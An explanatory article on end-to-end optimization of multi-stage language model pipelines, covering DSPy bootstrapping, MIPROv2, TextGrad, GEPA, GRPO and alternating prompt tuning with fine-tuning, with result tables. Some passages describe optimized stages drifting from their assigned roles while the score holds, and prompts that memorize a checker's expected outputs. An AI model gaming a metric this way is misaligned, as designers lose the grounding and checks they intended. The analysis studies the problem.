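# End-to-end optimization of language model pipelines, and whether their stages keep their roles

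## Language model programs and what there is to tune

A language model program is code that calls one or more language models in several steps, each with its own prompt, to complete one task. For example, a program might turn a question into search queries, fetch documents and write an answer from them. The designer gives each call a job. An optimizer can then adjust the prompt of every call, and often the model behind it, to raise the score of the program's final output. Engineers call this end-to-end optimization because the optimizer uses that one score to change every step.

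Developers at first wrote every prompt in such a chain by hand. In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) compared this to setting a classifier's weights by hand. They introduced a programming framework in which the developer declares what each call should do and a compiler builds the prompts or fine-tunes a small model. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) extended the automatic search to the wording of instructions in several calls at once. The same year, Soylu and colleagues combined prompt tuning with fine-tuning of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to programs with several calls in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, and presented the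 work at an ACM conference in May 2026.

### A running example

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Answering most of the questions requires facts from more than one article. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the album *Apple*. A paragraph on Mother Love Bone gives the frontman's name, Andrew Wood, and when he died. The answer, Malfunkshun, is in a different paragraph, on the album *Return to Olympus*, which describes Wood as the band's late singer.

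A small program can handle this with two stages. A stage is a step of the program with its own prompt and job, which the DSPy literature calls a module. The query writer takes the question and any passages already found, and writes a search query. The answerer takes the question and the passages, and writes a short answer. A retriever sits between the two stages. It is ordinary search software with no prompt and, in this example, nothing to tune. The code runs the query writer twice because the second search depends on a name that only the first search finds.

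| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Query writer, first call | The question | "Mother Love Bone member died before Apple release" |
| Retriever | That query | Paragraph on Mother Love Bone |
| Query writer, second call | The question and the first paragraph | "Andrew Wood earlier band" |
| Retriever | That query | Paragraph on *Return to Olympus* |
| Answerer | The question and both paragraphs | "Malfunkshun" |

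One complete run of the program on one input is a rollout. Its trace is the record of every stage's input and output, in order, much as the table sets it out. (Ziems and colleagues use "trace" for the record of a single call and "trajectory" for the whole sequence.)

A stage's role is the job the designer assigned to it. For example, the query writer's role is to find the right passages, and the answerer's role is to answer from them. The role prompt is the instructions that state the stage's role, such as "write a search query for the missing fact, and do not answer the question". A prompt may also contain demonstrations, which are input-output examples, such as a question paired with a query that found the right article. An agent is a stage that acts over several turns, often using tools or sending messages to other stages.

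The metric is the function that scores the program's final output. The simplest is exact match, which gives 1 if the program returns "Malfunkshun" and 0 otherwise. Other metrics give partial credit for overlapping words, and a metric can also be a program that calls a language model to judge the output on several criteria. When a training algorithm uses the score as its training signal, researchers call it the outcome reward.

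### Why only the end gets a score

Most programs have no labels for what their intermediate steps should produce. The answerer's correct output is known, because the dataset pairs the question with "Malfunkshun". A correct output for the query writer is much harder to specify, because many different queries could work, depending on the retriever's index and how well the answerer can use the passages. Labels for these queries would also become outdated whenever the designer added a stage or switched search engines. Khattab and colleagues therefore assume labels for the final output at most, so a redesigned pipeline needs another run of the optimizer but no new annotation.

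HotpotQA is a partial exception. Its crowd workers marked the sentences that support each answer, so a developer could check whether the query writer's searches retrieved the right paragraphs, but the workers did not provide the correct queries.

When only the final answer is scored, the optimizer has to work out which stage was responsible for the result. This is the problem of credit assignment. Suppose the program returns "Pearl Jam" and scores 0. The answerer may have had the right paragraph and picked the wrong name from it (a member of Pearl Jam compiled the Malfunkshun album), or the second query may have missed the paragraph, so that the answerer had to answer without it. A score of 1 is hardly more informative, because the answerer's model may have learned the fact during its original training and answered correctly even though both queries were useless. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues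 also note that a better prompt for one stage may leave the program's score unchanged until another stage improves.

### What an optimizer can change, and what it needs

DSPy's *Optimizers*, the library's guide to its tuning algorithms, lists three things an optimizer can change in a stage: its instructions, demonstrations and weights. For the query writer, an optimizer could add an instruction to search for one fact at a time, add three sample queries that worked on other questions, or further train the model that writes the queries.

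Prompt optimizers are algorithms that change only instructions and demonstrations. They only need to be able to call the model, so they work even on a commercial model whose weights are secret. A weight optimizer requires a model that the user can fine-tune. A prompt optimizer may rewrite the prompt that defines a stage's role, and anyone can read the new wording afterwards. A weight optimizer such as the one in Ziems et al. leaves every prompt unchanged but changes how the model responds to it, so a stage could behave differently after training even though its role prompt is the same.

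Ziems and colleagues put the whole aim in one expression. Write Π for all the prompts and Θ for all the weights. On an input x, the program produces a final output y and a trace ρ, and the metric μ scores the result with the help of metadata m, such as the correct answer. The optimizer looks for the Π and Θ that maximize the expected score:

E[ μ(y, ρ, x, m) ]

The program cannot access m while it runs. The metric includes the trace ρ, so a designer can score the intermediate steps too. Ziems and colleagues observe that, in practice, the metric typically depends on whether y is correct.

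To tune a program, a user must supply the program, some training inputs, a metric and a budget. DSPy's introductory documentation puts the minimum at five or ten inputs, possibly without labels, although unlabelled inputs help only if the metric doesn't need a correct answer. According to the same documentation, a typical simple run costs around $2 and takes around ten minutes. Heavier methods can cost much more, and DSPy's guide to optimizers lists two search-based prompt optimizers that can spend hundreds of dollars in model calls on a single run. Fine-tuning adds the cost of computing the new weights and hosting them, and the guide recommends trying it only once prompt tuning has stopped helping.

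### Policy gradients and GRPO

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights determine the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a model a policy. A policy-gradient method samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The method doesn't need correct outputs for the model to copy, so it suits stages without labels.

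The method needs a reference point for judging whether a score is high or low. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the advantage of an action as the action's value minus the value the policy would typically achieve from the same situation. A positive advantage raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage near zero has little effect. This typical value is called a baseline. As long as it does not depend on the action, subtracting it changes how noisy the estimated update is but not the update's expected direction.

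The widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes that network. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

Take the answerer on its own, with the question and both paragraphs in its prompt, and sample four answers: "Malfunkshun", "Pearl Jam", "Mother Love Bone" and "Malfunkshun" again. Exact match gives the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantage of each answer is

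(reward − mean) / standard deviation

which comes to +1, −1, −1, +1. GRPO applies that number to every token of the output in question, including any reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. A sound argument with a slip at the very end gets −1 from start to finish.

The advantages depend on how many answers in the group are correct. With one correct answer out of four, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare success therefore gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of this kind of training, describes a run on a task that the model could not do at all. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps,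 and with no success in any group, the model had nothing to learn from.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, as does a further division by the length of the output, and proposes dropping both. Without the division by the standard deviation, the four answers above would have advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of outputs can move the model. For each token, it divides the probability under the updated weights by the probability at the time of sampling, and it removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band. Verma describes a band of about 20 per cent either way as typical. For a token sampled with a probability of 0.30, the objective offers no further gain for raising the probability above 0.36 if the token's advantage is positive, or for lowering it below 0.24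 if the advantage is negative. A separate penalty, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one from which training began. After the update, the new policy generates the next batch.

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with about 144,000 questions, 64 sampled outputs per question, and a learned reward model to score them. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. GRPO saves memory, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, observes that practitioners often run it with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an output's advantage is defined only relative to the other outputs for the same prompt.

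All of this concerns a single model call. The running example makes three calls per rollout, each with a different prompt, so applying GRPO requires first deciding which outputs to compare with each other.

### LoRA adapters

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's original weights and trains two small matrices, A and B, for each chosen weight matrix W, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. These small matrices form an adapter, and an engineer can switch between tasks by swapping adapters while keeping the same large model.

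The query writer and the answerer can therefore share one base model and each have their own adapter weights, with little extra storage. Hu and colleagues used adapters to shrink the file for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would take about 354 gigabytes with adapters, including the base model, and 35 terabytes without. Two stages can also share one adapter, as in the experiments of Ziems and colleagues.

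Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the smallest possible adapter. The company attributes this to how little information the reward carries. Its MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each, which at one bit per sample makes 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter has some 3 million parameters. The estimate is rough, but it illustrates why credit assignment is hard in a program with several stages, where one bit or so per rollout has to guide all of them.

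### Why designers split the work

A capable model could answer the Malfunkshun question in a single call, perhaps without searching. Designers who split the task anyway usually want something besides the right answer, such as grounding. If the answerer works from retrieved passages, a reader can check the answer against them, whereas an answer from the model's recall comes with no source.

Cost is another reason, since a narrow job may suit a smaller, cheaper model. Khattab and colleagues found that programs compiled for models as small as the 770-million-parameter T5 were competitive with expert-written prompt chains for GPT-3.5. Stages that do not depend on each other can also run in parallel. For example, a program can look up Iron Maiden and AC/DC at the same time to find out whether they come from the same country.

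Ziems and colleagues stress control and testing. In a program, the code determines exactly what each stage receives, and a developer can test the query writer by itself on a hundred questions. When an agent appends every step to one growing conversation, individual steps are difficult to test alone, and later steps receive information they do not need. Sometimes restricting what a stage receives is the whole purpose of the program. In privacy-conscious delegation, one of the tasks in their experiments, a program gets help from another model while withholding personal details. A program that passed those details along would have failed, even if its answers improved.

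An exact-match score does not measure any of these benefits. The program still scores 1 if the query writer produces "Malfunkshun" from recall and searches for that name directly, or if the answerer ignores the passages and answers from recall. Either stage could leave its role in this way, a change called role drift, while the score stayed the same or rose. But the assigned division of labour may also be the best way to get correct answers, in which case training on the final score would reinforce it. The roles do not appear in the expression that the optimizer maximizes, so experiments are needed to find out whether tuning every stage for the final score preserves the split the designer intended.

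## Tuning the prompts of every stage

A prompt optimizer must assign credit among the stages and also find wording or examples worth trying, because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call the second task the proposal problem. Four well-known procedures do both, and they differ mainly in how much of each rollout they use. The oldest needs only a pass or fail result, while the most recent gives a second language model the trace and written comments on what went wrong.

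### Bootstrapped demonstrations

DSPy's original method adds demonstrations to the prompts and leaves the instructions unchanged. It runs the program on training questions, scores the final answers, and keeps the traces whose score reaches a threshold. Each stage's input and output in those traces become a demonstration for that stage. Khattab and colleagues call this bootstrapping because the program generates its own examples.

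Suppose the Mother Love Bone rollout ends in "Malfunkshun" and scores 1. The query writer gets two demonstrations from it, without anyone having to write a correct query. One pairs the question with "Mother Love Bone member died before Apple release", and the other pairs the question and the first paragraph with "Andrew Wood earlier band". The answerer gets one demonstration, which pairs the question and both paragraphs with "Malfunkshun".

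The method handles credit assignment by keeping every step of a successful run and discarding every step of a failed one. If the answerer recalled "Malfunkshun" after two useless searches, both queries would still pass the filter and become examples for the query writer to imitate. If the answerer made a mistake after two excellent queries, the optimizer would discard those queries. A program that never succeeds produces no demonstrations, although DSPy allows a stronger "teacher" program to supply the traces instead.

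Bootstrapping takes few rollouts. By default, DSPy collects at most four successful traces, so a program that answers 40% of its questions correctly needs about ten rollouts to collect four. A more thorough version repeats the process with different random seeds, scores each resulting program on a validation set, and returns the best. With the default 16 candidates and a validation set of 300 questions, scoring alone takes 4,800 rollouts.

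In 2023, Khattab and colleagues raised the accuracy of simple multi-hop question-answering programs from 32% to 46% with GPT-3.5, and from 22% to 41% with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Some of the improvement came from better program structure. The models are now obsolete, but DSPy still recommends bootstrapping as the first optimizer to try.

### MIPRO and MIPROv2

MIPRO (Multi-prompt Instruction Proposal Optimizer) tunes instructions and demonstrations together. It first bootstraps several candidate sets of demonstrations for each stage. A language model called the proposer then drafts several instructions for each stage, using summaries of the training data and the program's code, along with some of the bootstrapped demonstrations. For the query writer, it might draft "search for one missing fact at a time", "find the name in the passage that links to the answer, and search for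 it" and "use at most six keywords".

MIPRO next chooses a combination of instructions and demonstrations for the whole program. With three instructions and three sets of demonstrations per stage, the query writer and the answerer each have nine possible prompts, which makes 81 versions of the program. Running them all on every training question would waste computation, so MIPRO fits a surrogate model, a statistical predictor of how well an untested combination will score that takes little computation to run. It repeatedly picks a promising combination, runs the program on a small random batch of questions, and updates the surrogate with the average score. At intervals it runs the combinations with the best averages on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best of those.

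The surrogate is a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It divides past trials into good and bad ones and favours choices that are more common among the good ones. Suppose that after 12 trials, the instruction about the linking name appears in three of the four best trials (75%) and in one of the other eight (12.5%). The search will then try that instruction more often. The estimator can also detect joint effects, for example that this instruction helps only when the answerer's demonstrations show how to combine two paragraphs.

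MIPRO assigns credit by varying all the stages at once and inferring from many trials which choices are associated with high scores. It needs many trials because each one is noisy. For a program that is right half the time, the average over 25 questions has a standard error of ten percentage points, which is larger than the gain from most prompt changes.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues considered two alternatives. Changing one stage at a time makes it clearer which change mattered, but in preliminary experiments it was no more effective and took much longer. They also tried giving the proposer a history of earlier instructions and their scores, so that it could infer the credit itself and write better instructions as it went. MIPRO's surrogate can infer credit, but it can only choose among instructions drafted at the start. If none of the three instructions for the query writer mentions looking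 for the linking name, the search can't add it.

With Llama 3 8B, a leading open model of its size in 2024, MIPRO beat the baseline optimizers on five of seven programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy. Demonstrations often produced the largest gains, but instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules.

DSPy now distributes MIPRO as MIPROv2, with light, medium and heavy budgets. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a competing optimizer, used the heavy setting, which drafts 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations per stage. Two stages then have 104,976 possible combinations, and the runs took between 2,270 and 6,926 rollouts, depending on the task. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a study of prompt optimization for teams of agents, limited MIPRO to three instructions and three sets of demonstrations per agent, and to three trials. For a team of two, that would test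 three of the 81 combinations, so a poor result would be weak evidence against the method.

### TextGrad

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error at the output and computes a gradient for each weight. The gradient is a number that describes how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) replaces these numbers with written criticism.

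For the rollout that ended in "Pearl Jam", an evaluating model first criticizes the answer. It might write that Pearl Jam is wrong and that neither paragraph mentions an earlier band of Wood's. In a second call, a model receives the answerer's prompt, its output and this criticism, and gives advice on the prompt, perhaps to require support from the passages. The same procedure produces criticism of the passages, which lacked a paragraph on Wood's earlier career, then of the second query, which did not name him, and finally of the query writer's prompt. An optimizer model then rewrites both prompts based on the advice.

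For a variable v, such as a prompt or a query, the rule is

criticism(v) = all of critique(v, w, criticism(w)), for every w computed from v

The code calls the query writer twice, so its prompt receives criticism from both calls. Credit assignment therefore depends on the criticizing model's judgement at every step. Yuksekgonul and colleagues explicitly assume that current models can reason about the individual components of the system.

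The analogy with gradients holds for the order of computation. Feedback on an early stage depends on feedback on the later ones, as in the chain rule, and a variable used in several places receives feedback from each. The framework also processes questions in batches, as in gradient-based training, and can imitate momentum by including earlier versions of a prompt when rewriting it.

The analogy with gradients is inexact. A small enough step against a nonzero gradient reduces the error, but acting on a criticism may not, because the criticism has no size and may be mistaken. Numerical gradients from different examples add up, so opposing ones cancel, while TextGrad concatenates the criticisms and leaves the optimizer model to reconcile them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves call the gradients a metaphor. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*,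 Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this family of methods and found that they often improve performance, but that the analogy does not accurately explain how they behave.

Later work tried to fix particular weaknesses. TextGrad does not check its own reasoning, so *TextualVerifier* (2025) has a model write variants of each reasoning step and take a majority vote. The best configuration raised a score from 68.2% to 70.4%, but needed 5.9 more model calls on average. Criticism can also reach the wrong stage. If the optimizer revises the answerer's prompt in response to a complaint about a missing paragraph, the new prompt may tell the answerer to compensate for bad searches. *TextResNet* (2026) separates feedback about what a component should have done from feedback that belongs to earlier components, and its rewriting prompt tells the optimizer model to ignore the second kind.

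Each TextGrad update runs the program once per question in the batch, makes at most one criticism call for each connection between variables, and makes further calls to rewrite the prompts. The number of program runs can be small, but the criticism requires additional model calls. Several of the original results come from a different use, improving a single answer to a single problem. On a set of difficult programming problems, for example, TextGrad raised GPT-4o's completion rate from 23% to 36% by revising each solution. Among its prompt-tuning results, accuracy on an item-counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

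### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines written feedback with an evolutionary search. Agrawal and colleagues split the training data into a feedback set, from which the optimizer learns, and a validation set, which it uses only for scoring. A pool of candidate programs initially contains just the original program. The optimizer then repeats the following steps until it runs out of rollouts:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool, by a rule explained below.
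2. Pick one stage of that candidate, taking the stages in turn.
3. Run the candidate on three questions from the feedback set, and record the traces, the scores and any written feedback.
4. Give a "reflection" model the stage's current prompt with these records, and have it write new instructions.
5. Run the changed program on the same three questions. If the average score has not improved, discard it.
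6. If the score has improved, add the new program to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average.

Suppose it is the query writer's turn, and one of the three questions is about Mother Love Bone. The second search missed the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*. The feedback names the missing document, and the trace shows that the second query only rephrased the question. The reflection model might therefore add an instruction to search for the person named in the first paragraph. GEPA produced a very similar instruction on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini. The starting prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The final prompt included instructions to avoid paraphrasing the question and to look for documents about connected entities. One of its examples was a query for the population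 of the Madeira archipelago when the first search had found only a small parish.

DSPy's *GEPA in depth* emphasizes that GEPA depends on a metric that returns feedback as well as a score. The feedback can be compiler errors, failed test cases or the documents still missing after each search.

The candidate-selection rule prevents the search from working only on whichever program is currently ahead. Suppose four programs have these scores for partial credit on four validation questions:

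| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.625 |

GEPA first finds the top score on each question. B has it on questions 1, 2 and 4 (tied with D on question 1), and C has it on question 3. GEPA drops A because it has no top score, and D because B does at least as well on every question and better on two. B and C form the Pareto set. GEPA picks B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the top score. It keeps C, despite C's lower average than D, because C may contain an instruction that solves a kind of question B cannot.

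Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 when the search always developed the best candidate and 5.11 when it kept the best four. An optional step called merge combines stages from different branches, such as the query writer from one and the answerer from another. Merging raised the average by about one point with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it by more than two with Qwen3 8B, where the merged program scored 28.23% on one task, below the unoptimized program's 36.90%.

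GEPA leaves credit assignment to the reflection model, which has to infer from a trace what the selected stage did wrong. Only one stage changes at a time, so any gain on the three questions must come from that rewrite or from chance. But because GEPA takes the stages in turn, the answerer gets a new prompt even when the searches caused all the failures, and a rewrite that helps by changing what the answerer does would pass the acceptance test.

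GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation. A rejected rewrite takes six rollouts, and an accepted one takes another 300 on HotpotQA, where the validation set has 300 questions. The paper's budget of 6,871 rollouts there therefore allowed at most 21 accepted rewrites. GEPA learned from only 79 to 737 rollouts, depending on the task, by the time it found its best prompts. Agrawal and colleagues suggest validating on fewer questions, and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tests a variant that uses predicted validation scores to help choose which candidates to explore.

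### GEPA against MIPROv2 and GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared the optimizers on six tasks. Four use programs with several stages: HotpotQA, HoVer (finding the documents needed to check a claim), IFBench (obeying precise output constraints) and PUPA, the privacy-conscious delegation task. The other two, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, are mathematics tests that the program answers in a single call. GEPA used roughly as many rollouts as MIPROv2 on each task. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task and trained LoRA adapters on groups of 12 outputs. The table gives percentage scores on held-out test questions with Qwen3 8B.

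| Task | Unoptimized | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
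| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average is about six points above GRPO's and seven above MIPROv2's. Its clearest wins are on the retrieval tasks. It leads GRPO by a negligible 0.7 points on LiveBench-Math, which has roughly 123 questions. GRPO leads by six points on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 problems, each run five times, so the difference is nine answers out of 150.

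GRPO could not train GPT-4.1 Mini because the model's weights are closed. On that model, GEPA averaged 65.22%, TextGrad 59.14%, MIPROv2 58.67% and the unoptimized program 53.03%. Prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B still averaged 62.03% on GPT-4.1 Mini.

The comparison with GRPO is good evidence about small training budgets but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can achieve. GRPO improved the HotpotQA score by only one point, which suggests that training had barely started to work. According to the paper, recent GRPO projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Using adapters probably doesn't explain the gap, since full fine-tuning left a similar one on a two-search version of HoVer.

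The optimizers also received different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents that each stage had yet to retrieve, which requires supporting-fact labels that most datasets lack. GRPO and MIPROv2 received only a score, and TextGrad received written feedback without the comments on individual stages. Using such comments is GEPA's main selling point, so the test demonstrates the method fairly. But it does not show how much of GEPA's 19-point lead over GRPO on HotpotQA would remain if the metric returned only right or wrong.

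### Results from other groups

Other groups' experiments confirm that GEPA can produce large gains, though several of these groups were promoting a rival method. The most direct check on the original numbers is *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026), which ran MIPROv2's heavy setting on the same six tasks with the same Qwen3 8B model. MIPROv2 gained 6.5 points on average, from 51.08% to 57.57%, compared with 2.6 points in the GEPA paper. On AIME-2025 it rose from 47.33% to 58.00%, but in the GEPA paper it fell from 27.33% to 20.00%. The unoptimized program's score on that task therefore differed by 20 points between the two papers. This difference in set-up is larger than most of the gaps between optimizers, so GEPA's margin over MIPROv2 in the original table deserves some caution.

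The starting prompt also matters a great deal. *ESPO* (2026) started the optimizers from deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets. These prompts averaged 31.12%, and adding bootstrapped demonstrations lowered the average slightly to 29.65%, because the misleading instruction stayed in place above them. GEPA reached 70.91%, and the paper's own method 74.67%. So reflection can fix a bad prompt, but a developer who starts with a sensible one has much less to gain.

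*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined a case in which GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's exact-match score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8% in a single optimization run, a statistically significant gain. The new prompt told the model to output only the final answer and to use the expected format, such as exact values instead of decimals. Many of the extra points therefore came from answers that had been close to the answer key and now matched it. This improvement is useful if the format matters, but it doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics.

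On harder reasoning benchmarks, *p1* (2026) found that GEPA scored close to the unoptimized model, and concluded from the learned prompts that GEPA memorizes. The worst result comes from *MAGE* (2026), which used 30 training examples. GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on held-out questions, against 62.4% for the original prompt, because a few similar failures had pushed the instructions towards a narrow strategy. A fixed prompt to reason step by step scored 70.0%. GEPA keeps the original program in its pool and can return it if nothing beats it in validation, so the 28-point fall suggests that the validation data were too few or too similar to the training examples to expose the problem.

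Memorization results partly from GEPA's design. The standard request to the reflection model is to collect niche facts about the task and include them in the instructions. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a test on command-line tasks, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the added text was lessons for particular tasks, including file paths and the exact output that the checking program looked for. Such notes are useful only if the same tasks come up again.

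The evidence on moving prompts between models is also mixed. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 and raised that model's algebra score from 91.67% to 100%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, hand-written prompts did better than the transferred ones on both benchmarks. The scores move in steps of about 2.8 points, which would fit a test of 36 answers, so the algebra gain may be only three answers. Rerunning the optimizer, or at least the evaluation, is safer after changing the model.

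### Choosing an optimizer

Before running a prompt search, a developer should write a careful instruction by hand and score it on held-out questions, since MAGE's fixed prompt suggests that a program may not need optimizing. If the program still fails, the developer can usually find the reason in its traces.

If the stages can do the task but produce the wrong format or style, demonstrations are the natural remedy, and bootstrapping can supply them with a few rollouts. If the prompt omits a rule, such as which information counts as private in PUPA, new instructions are more likely to help. MIPROv2's results with GPT-4.1 Mini show how much the better choice depends on the task. On HotpotQA, it gained nothing from new instructions alone but 20 points when it could also add demonstrations. On PUPA, it scored 91.85% with instructions alone and 83.37% with both. MIPROv2 can run either way, so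 a developer can test both settings.

The choice between MIPROv2 and GEPA depends largely on the metric. A metric that returns an explanation of failures favours GEPA, but according to DSPy, MIPROv2 may do better on the same budget if the metric returns only a number. TextGrad is harder to recommend for tuning prompts, because its average in the GEPA paper was only half a point above MIPROv2's and six points below GEPA's. It is still a reasonable choice for improving a single solution, such as a piece of code, when a model or a set of tests can provide feedback on it.

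The amount of available data also limits prompt tuning. DSPy suggests plain bootstrapping with about ten examples, bootstrapping with random search with 50 or more, and MIPROv2 with at least 200 examples and runs of 40 or more trials. According to its guide, instructions tend to generalize better than demonstrations, but the failures with 30 examples show that instructions can also overfit badly.

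The search often costs little. With GPT-4.1 Mini, Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA and $76 on MIPROv2 for all six tasks, or about $13 to $14 per task. Prompt length can matter more than the search cost over time, because the developer pays for every prompt token on each call. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which included several full demonstrations.

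## Alternating prompt tuning with fine-tuning

If tuning the prompts isn't enough, a developer can still change the model's weights. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) proposes BetterTogether, an algorithm that tunes the prompts, fine-tunes the model on the program's own successful runs, and then tunes the prompts again for the new weights.

### The procedure

1. Tune the prompts. Soylu and colleagues used bootstrapped demonstrations with random search.
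2. Run the tuned program on every training question and keep the traces that end in a correct answer.
3. Split each trace into its model calls. Each call becomes a training example, with the stage's input on one side and its output on the other.
4. In each example, replace the tuned prompt with the original plain one.
5. Pool the examples from all stages and fine-tune one LoRA adapter on them.
6. Give every stage the new weights, and tune the prompts again.

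The successful Mother Love Bone rollout would give three training examples, two for the query writer and one for the answerer. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each recorded output, including any reasoning before the query or answer. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't use failed runs, because the filter has already discarded them. Researchers also call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Step 4 removes the demonstrations from the training data. The query writer had these worked examples in its prompt when it produced its queries, and fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the same queries without them.

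All the stages share one set of weights, and only their prompts differ. Training on an example from the answerer therefore also changes the model that writes the queries. As in bootstrapping, the filter keeps useless queries from any run that happened to end in the right answer. A developer can delete a bad example from a prompt but must retrain the model to remove its influence from the weights.

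### The 2024 experiment

Soylu and colleagues compared eight sequences on three tasks, of which only HotpotQA uses a program with several stages. That program resembles the running example, except that the two searches are separate stages with their own prompts. The task had 1,000 training and 1,500 test questions. The other two programs each make one call. The GSM8K program solves school mathematics problems, with 1,000 for training and 1,319 for testing. The Iris program sorts flowers into three species from their measurements, using a classic dataset of 150 flowers, with only 50 for training and 50 for testing.

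The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. "P" is a round of prompt tuning and "W" is a round of fine-tuning the weights. A dash means the untuned program produced too few correct traces for fine-tuning.

| Sequence | HotpotQA: Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K: Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Iris: Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
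|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 40.3 | 24.0 | 72.7 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 |
| P | 33.8 | 33.3 | **46.9** | 46.4 | 26.0 | 77.9 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 79.3 |
| W | 22.9 | 12.2 | 34.8 | 40.7 | 24.0 | 75.1 | 29.3 | – | 37.3 |
| P, P | 33.8 | 32.6 | 46.5 | 47.7 | 24.7 | 77.6 | 59.3 | 64.0 | **82.0** |
| W, W | 24.0 | 13.0 | 34.4 | 42.8 | 24.1 | 44.1 | 38.0 | – | 39.3 |
| P, W | 36.3 | 32.7 | 42.8 | 47.3 | **27.3** | 77.6 | 30.7 | 26.7 | 44.0 |
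| W, P | 33.0 | 34.2 | 43.6 | **48.3** | 26.6 | **78.9** | **66.7** | – | 78.7 |
| P, W, P | **37.6** | **34.8** | 46.7 | 46.8 | 26.3 | 77.0 | 52.7 | **65.3** | 79.3 |

A mixed sequence scored highest in seven of the nine columns: P-W-P in three, W-P in three and P-W in one. The two exceptions were both with Llama 3, the strongest of the three models.

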